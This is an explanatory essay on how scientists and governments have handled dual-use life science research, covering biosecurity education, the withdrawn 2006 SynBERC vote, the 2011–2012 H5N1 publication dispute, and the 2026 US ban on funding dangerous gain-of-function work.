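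The signatories accepted the WHO's view that many scientists lack basic awareness of misuse, though they acknowledged that the evidence came from many smaller projects rather than a large systematic survey. They wanted education for policymakers as well as practising scientists, and an office that would involve companies and universities. This audience was wider than the life scientists addressed by earlier plans, which fits what Edwards had heard about silos.

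Some of the old problems remained. Hobson and colleagues observed that responsible research programmes, by then common in synthetic biology, rarely dealt with biosecurity openly. British amateur groups' only formal contact with policy appeared to be registering with the workplace safety regulator. Anything else they did about safety and security was on their own initiative.

The signatories also thought that teaching Britain's many thousands of life scientists properly would take far more money, over a longer period, than anyone had yet envisaged. Britain and Canada had paid for teaching materials and translations for use overseas. In Britain, London Metropolitan University had set up a research centre that planned an education hub to develop a curriculum and training facilities.

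BWC members agreed in 2011 to review relevant science every year, and *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* notes that they highlighted education and awareness-raising. *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research*, from July 2025, describes a more recent effort, the Youth for Biosecurity Fellowship, through which the United Nations disarmament office trains early-career researchers from the Global South. Some former fellows have since contributed to national policy.

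The other is a dual-use workshop that iGEM introduced in 2021. iGEM seems a good place for one, because the competition brings biologists and engineers together while they are designing something. Fifteen teams identified dual-use risks in their own projects that year. One of them had attended the iGEM workshop, and three had attended similar workshops run by local synthetic biology associations, so most seem to have spotted the risk without a workshop. We would need figures on the teams that attended and reported no risks to tell whether the workshops helped.

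Ordinary university training still tends to leave the subject out. The *Biosecurity Bioethics Education Resource* (2025) from EBRC, a US engineering biology consortium, describes education in biosecurity and bioethics as "generally an afterthought". Biosafety training is compulsory for laboratory work in the United States, but some trainees do only the minimum required, so making biosecurity training compulsory as well would not guarantee much interest. *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology* recommends compulsory teaching for engineering students too, but even it proposes putting the material into life science curricula, where most engineers would never come across it.

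## Case studies of engagement: SynBERC and the H5N1 influenza research

Compulsory training ensures that scientists have heard of misuse. But in two cases that Edwards examined, the leading scientists had already heard of it, and attempts to agree on what to do still failed. One was a plan for synthetic biologists to vote on their own security measures in 2006, and the other was a dispute over two bird flu papers in 2011 and 2012.

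### The 2006 vote

American synthetic biologists were arguing about misuse before funders required it. In 2004 the geneticist George Church proposed controls on DNA synthesis that resembled those on drugs and nuclear material and gave security agencies such as the FBI a prominent role. Some of his colleagues disliked the idea. Robert Carlson wrote after the field's first international conference that licensing scientists would create a false sense of security. Drew Endy thought scientists could instead use their power as customers. In November 2005 *New Scientist* warned that terrorists might place orders with DNA companies, and three days later it reported that Endy's laboratory would buy only from companies with transparent procedures for screening orders.

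Edwards describes the federal government's approach between 2003 and 2006 as "wait and see", and the FBI seems to have supported these scientists' efforts to govern themselves.

The Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center (SynBERC) grew out of the same 2004 conference. Engineers and life scientists from several American institutions proposed it. The National Science Foundation funded it from the summer of 2006, on the condition that it study the social implications of its work, particularly in light of concerns about terrorism. Stephen Maurer, of Berkeley's public policy school, led this part of SynBERC for only a few weeks.

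Maurer also had grants from the Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation to find out what synthetic biologists could do together about safety and security. His project interviewed experts and planned public meetings. A few months before the field's second international conference, in 2006, he and two co-authors published a set of options for scientists to vote on there. They wanted synthetic biologists to

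- buy only from DNA companies that adopted good screening practices by a set date,
- help improve the screening methods,
- set up a biosecurity hotline,
- teach students about dual use,
- reach out to amateur biologists, and
- bring dual-use expertise into existing bioethics and biosafety reviews.

The buying pledge had the most force, because a company that refused to screen orders would lose academic customers. Maurer and his co-authors were confident of support. They wrote that six years of almost continuous discussion had given synthetic biologists a solid understanding of the risks, and that the interviews had established what people were "prepared to vote for".

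The conference never held the vote. Researchers from other parts of SynBERC discussed the plan privately. Jay Keasling, the Berkeley engineer who directed the centre, withdrew it with colleagues "at the very last moment", in the words of Paul Rabinow and Gaymon Bennett, who worked on SynBERC's social research after Maurer.

Maurer gave several reasons for the withdrawal. Some of the organisers wanted more time to think. Others thought the conference needed a constitution before it could vote on anything, or feared that a vote would be divisive. Some hesitated out of respect for activists, led by the ETC Group, who fiercely opposed the plan. The activists compared it to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists drew up their own safety rules for genetic engineering, and called this approach undemocratic and biased in favour of science.

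Edwards mentions another possible reason. The Sloan Foundation was funding a rival project, involving the J. Craig Venter Institute, that would examine options for federal oversight and publish its results after the conference. Scientists who expected an authoritative report may have seen little point in voting first.

These explanations are compatible, and the evidence doesn't show which mattered most. Maurer had designed the plan and Rabinow took over his post, so neither was a neutral witness. Still, lack of awareness plays little part in any of the explanations. People who wanted more time may not have understood the proposals well enough to vote, but the other explanations concern who had the authority to make rules and whether it was wise to try.

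The activists' objection is more convincing when scientists decide among themselves which research is safe enough, because the public then bears a risk it had no say in. A promise to buy DNA only from careful companies mainly restricts the scientists who make it, so the objection is weaker there.

Some of the work survived. Later reports drew on the project's drafts and on an online resolution, and Kelle's European interviewees knew the conference's declaration on screening better than any other item. But Maurer thought that the ETC Group and similar organisations, which took part in the next two conferences, would prevent any more votes of this kind.

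SynBERC's social research remained contentious. Rabinow, an anthropologist at Berkeley, and Kenneth Oye, a political scientist at MIT, took it over from Maurer at the end of summer 2006. After disagreements about its purpose and what it should produce, SynBERC removed Rabinow as head of the research at the end of 2010 and appointed Endy.

Endy's appointment put one of the field's leading figures in charge of studying the field's effects on society, which probably made independent criticism harder. It doesn't suggest that SynBERC had lost interest in security, since Endy had supported screening for years. The National Science Foundation required someone to study those effects, but its requirement didn't establish the purpose of the research. Britain's synthetic biology networks had the same difficulty.

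### The H5N1 papers

The scientists had already finished the research when the flu dispute began. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin led separate projects on H5N1, a type of bird flu. Each produced a form of the virus that could spread between mammals through the air. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects through its infectious disease institute, and both teams had written papers for publication.

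The NSABB, which reviewed the papers in November 2011, had limited resources and could only give advice. It had up to 25 voting members, an annual budget of about $541,000 and no full-time staff of its own, and an NIH official approved its agendas. The board recommended removing details that someone could use directly to do harm, and adding an explanation of the work's value to public health and of the security rules that covered it. The NIH eventually supported this advice.

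Edwards, Revill and Bezuidenhout (2014), in *From Cases to Capacity?*, remark that this should have ended the matter, but the dispute grew. The editor of *Science* said the journal would remove details only if the government had a written plan for supplying them to scientists who needed them for public health. The World Health Organization (WHO) worried that the experiments could undermine agreements on sharing samples of pandemic flu viruses. Newspapers ran alarming stories, and prominent flu researchers attacked the NSABB's reasoning on technical grounds.

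Flu researchers then announced a 60-day pause and asked the board to reconsider. The pause lasted more than a year. The Dutch government meanwhile asked Fouchier to apply for an export permit before he presented his research abroad.

In February 2012 a WHO technical meeting supported publishing both papers in full. The NSABB then reviewed revised versions. It unanimously recommended full publication of Kawaoka's paper and voted 12–6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's. The board said the revised papers did not appear to enable immediate misuse, and that new evidence suggested knowledge of specific mutations could help public health officials watch for dangerous strains.

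The reversal was less complete than it sounds, because the board was judging different texts. It was still controversial, and Michael Osterholm, who dissented, complained that the board had received a very one-sided picture of the risks and benefits, based on an inadequate assessment of the threat.

The scientists who defended the research knew what their critics feared, so more information about misuse would have done little to settle the disagreement. Fouchier had followed the Dutch security rules, and in April 2012 he told a meeting at the Royal Society that his team was right to do the work and should publish it. He accepted that security specialists should help regulate the conditions of research, but not choose its subjects. Peter Palese, who had worked on reconstructing the 1918 flu virus, argued that the most dangerous pathogens are the most important to study. A researcher at an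 American national laboratory disagreed and was willing to accept slower research in return for more security.

### Do scientists face a dilemma?

Policymakers and ethicists often describe such cases as dual-use dilemmas. Edwards and colleagues accept that this framing is useful for raising awareness and teaching. A case with serious arguments on both sides gives a class something to discuss, as the mousepox slides did in Dando and Rappert's seminars. But Edwards and colleagues think the dilemma framing is a poor basis for deciding how to govern research.

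One of their objections is that scientists rarely experience a dilemma, by which they mean a paralysing moment when someone feels torn between doing good and preventing harm. In a 2010 research report, Jim Whitman asked why dual-use dilemmas were so rare when dual-use issues were so common. According to Edwards and colleagues, he answered that scientists and institutions usually treat these issues as ordinary questions of cost and benefit, and often don't notice them or consider them somebody else's responsibility. Whitman also thought writers on ethics paid too little attention to the structures in which scientists work.

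Edwards and colleagues find the same thing in the H5N1 case. Fouchier and his colleagues had followed the rules and showed no sign of ethical doubt. Edwards and colleagues attribute the research pause largely to politics rather than to the paralysis of a real dilemma, because it came after the NSABB's decision and the political reaction to it. The timing supports their view better than the scientists' public statements do, since a researcher under attack has good reason to keep any doubts private.

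The objection also depends on what counts as a dilemma. In *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, Miller and Selgelid (2007) say a dilemma exists when the same research could do good and could also help other people do harm, even if the researcher means well. Under this definition, the researcher doesn't have to feel torn or even notice the dilemma. Their opening example is the accidental mousepox result.

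On that definition, dilemmas could be common even though scientists seldom experience them. Whitman's observation would then support more education, because scientists would be overlooking real problems.

The mousepox example has a weakness, though. Miller and Selgelid say that the team should have pursued the research because it might have helped control plagues of mice, and should not have pursued it because of what it led to. The team didn't foresee the result, so it faced no such choice when planning the experiment. It had a real choice only afterwards, when deciding whether to publish. A dilemma that nobody has noticed can't guide anyone's decision, and on this point Edwards and colleagues have the stronger argument. American policy relied on researchers and local committees to spot difficult cases and refer them for review. If they rarely recognise such cases, the system will fail,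 however many dilemmas exist in principle.

Edwards and colleagues also object that treating dual use as a series of dilemmas leaves out larger political choices. A local committee can decide whether one laboratory should do one experiment, but it can't decide whether governments should ever fund that type of research or judge where a whole line of work is likely to lead. During the H5N1 dispute, the NSABB member Lynn Enquist asked how many laboratories should be working in the same direction, which neither the researchers nor their universities could have answered.

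This objection is more persuasive, but it applies better to American policy than to Miller and Selgelid. They say that both governments and researchers face the dilemma, discuss secret biodefence projects, and ask who should decide which research is permissible. One can call something a dilemma and still think that a national government should resolve it.

The dispute also led to different conclusions about education. Novossiolova, Minehata and Dando, in *The Creation of a Contagious H5N1 Influenza Virus* (2012), argued that the dispute had exposed severe limits in the review of research proposals and publications. They wanted scientists to learn their responsibilities under the BWC and help strengthen the treaty. Such teaching might lead someone to raise concerns about an experiment before it begins, when it is easier to change. But it might not have changed the minds of Fouchier or Palese,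 who thought the research protected people.

In *Responsibilities or Requirements*, Jo Husbands (2014) of the US National Academy of Sciences compares two other ways of presenting the subject to scientists. Husbands explains that security officials and diplomats naturally start with what the law requires. The alternative is to start with what a responsible scientist should do, and to treat dual use as part of research integrity. For example, a report by two international networks of science academies advises researchers to consider possible harmful consequences when they plan a project.

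Considering the consequences can become a habit that doesn't depend on a crisis. It also seems a better way to approach the engineers in synthetic biology, who may not think laws about germs apply to them. But Fouchier could have accepted everything Husbands proposed and still defended his experiment as responsible science. Husbands also offers no evidence that this approach changes behaviour. She regards the two approaches as compatible, which seems right, since a sense of responsibility is of limited use to someone who doesn't know the rules.

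### What local review leaves out

Edwards developed the point about larger choices in his 2014 article on synthetic biology and responsible innovation. He began with the German Ethics Council's proposal for a legal definition of dual-use research of concern and a central committee that researchers would have to consult before starting certain work. The council also wanted legal duties for people outside the research team, including funders and publishers. Most other countries relied on a patchwork of largely voluntary measures.

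According to Edwards, nobody was clearly in charge of developing dual-use policy. Governments had shown little interest in new laws on synthetic biology, beyond small changes to existing laboratory safety and security rules. He noted that regulators could still help scientists' own initiatives with money, political support and technical advice. Maurer's proposed hotline, for example, would have needed someone to run it.

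Despite the talk of best practice at SynBERC and elsewhere, nobody had invested much in studying how different institutions across a country handled dual-use questions in practice. Edwards warned that without such research, much of the discussion would remain the "speculative ethics" that Marris and Rose had complained about.

His most serious complaint was that the emphasis on local review had narrowed the American debate. *Synthetic Genomics*, the 2007 report from the Sloan-funded project, largely left out problems that local institutions couldn't identify and manage, and other major American reports did much the same. As a result, the possibility that a state might use synthetic biology to develop weapons was largely absent from American discussion.

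A university committee can check whether a student has secured a freezer, but it would struggle to notice this danger because it can't tell whether a government will use a published method in a secret programme ten years later. The BWC is meant to deal with states but can't check on them either. Edwards thought people could imagine endless ways to misuse synthetic biology, while institutions had limited capacity to deal with the more realistic ones. He did not claim that the field was an imminent threat.

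### American oversight in 2026

The United States has since moved from asking scientists to identify risky work towards refusing to fund some of it. An executive order in May 2025 suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and, according to NIH's *Implementation Update*, overrode the agency's implementation of the 2024 dual-use policy. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the 2024 policy on 20 July and banned funding for such research.

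The new policy defines dangerous gain-of-function research as work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could seriously harm society. Five of the seven closely match the Fink report's experiments of concern. The Fink committee wanted experts to review such experiments, but the government now bans federal funding for those that meet its definition. Because one of the seven ways is making an agent more transmissible, the NIH probably could not fund the two H5N1 projects today.

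Researchers who apply for federal money must state in writing whether their work might fall under the ban. If it might, a committee at their institution reviews it, and a single national body then advises the funding agency. The national body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers report no concern. Scientists who fail to recognise and report dangerous research that arises unexpectedly can lose their grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years. Universities must also train researchers on the subject every year.

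This is what Husbands called starting with requirements. It addresses some of Edwards's criticisms, because one body is clearly responsible for review and the audits could provide information about local practice. The ban is also a political decision about a whole class of research, which case-by-case review could not produce. The policy bars federal funding for life science research in countries of concern, but it does little to address what governments might do with research that remains legal. The ban also does not cover private research or most purely computational work.

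The American Society for Microbiology objected that the categories were broad enough to impede the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and training instead.

Funding agencies had 120 days, until mid-November, to issue guidance. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a page of regulatory updates, still advised institutions to watch for the guidance. Projects that the NIH had identified as potentially dangerous remained on hold.
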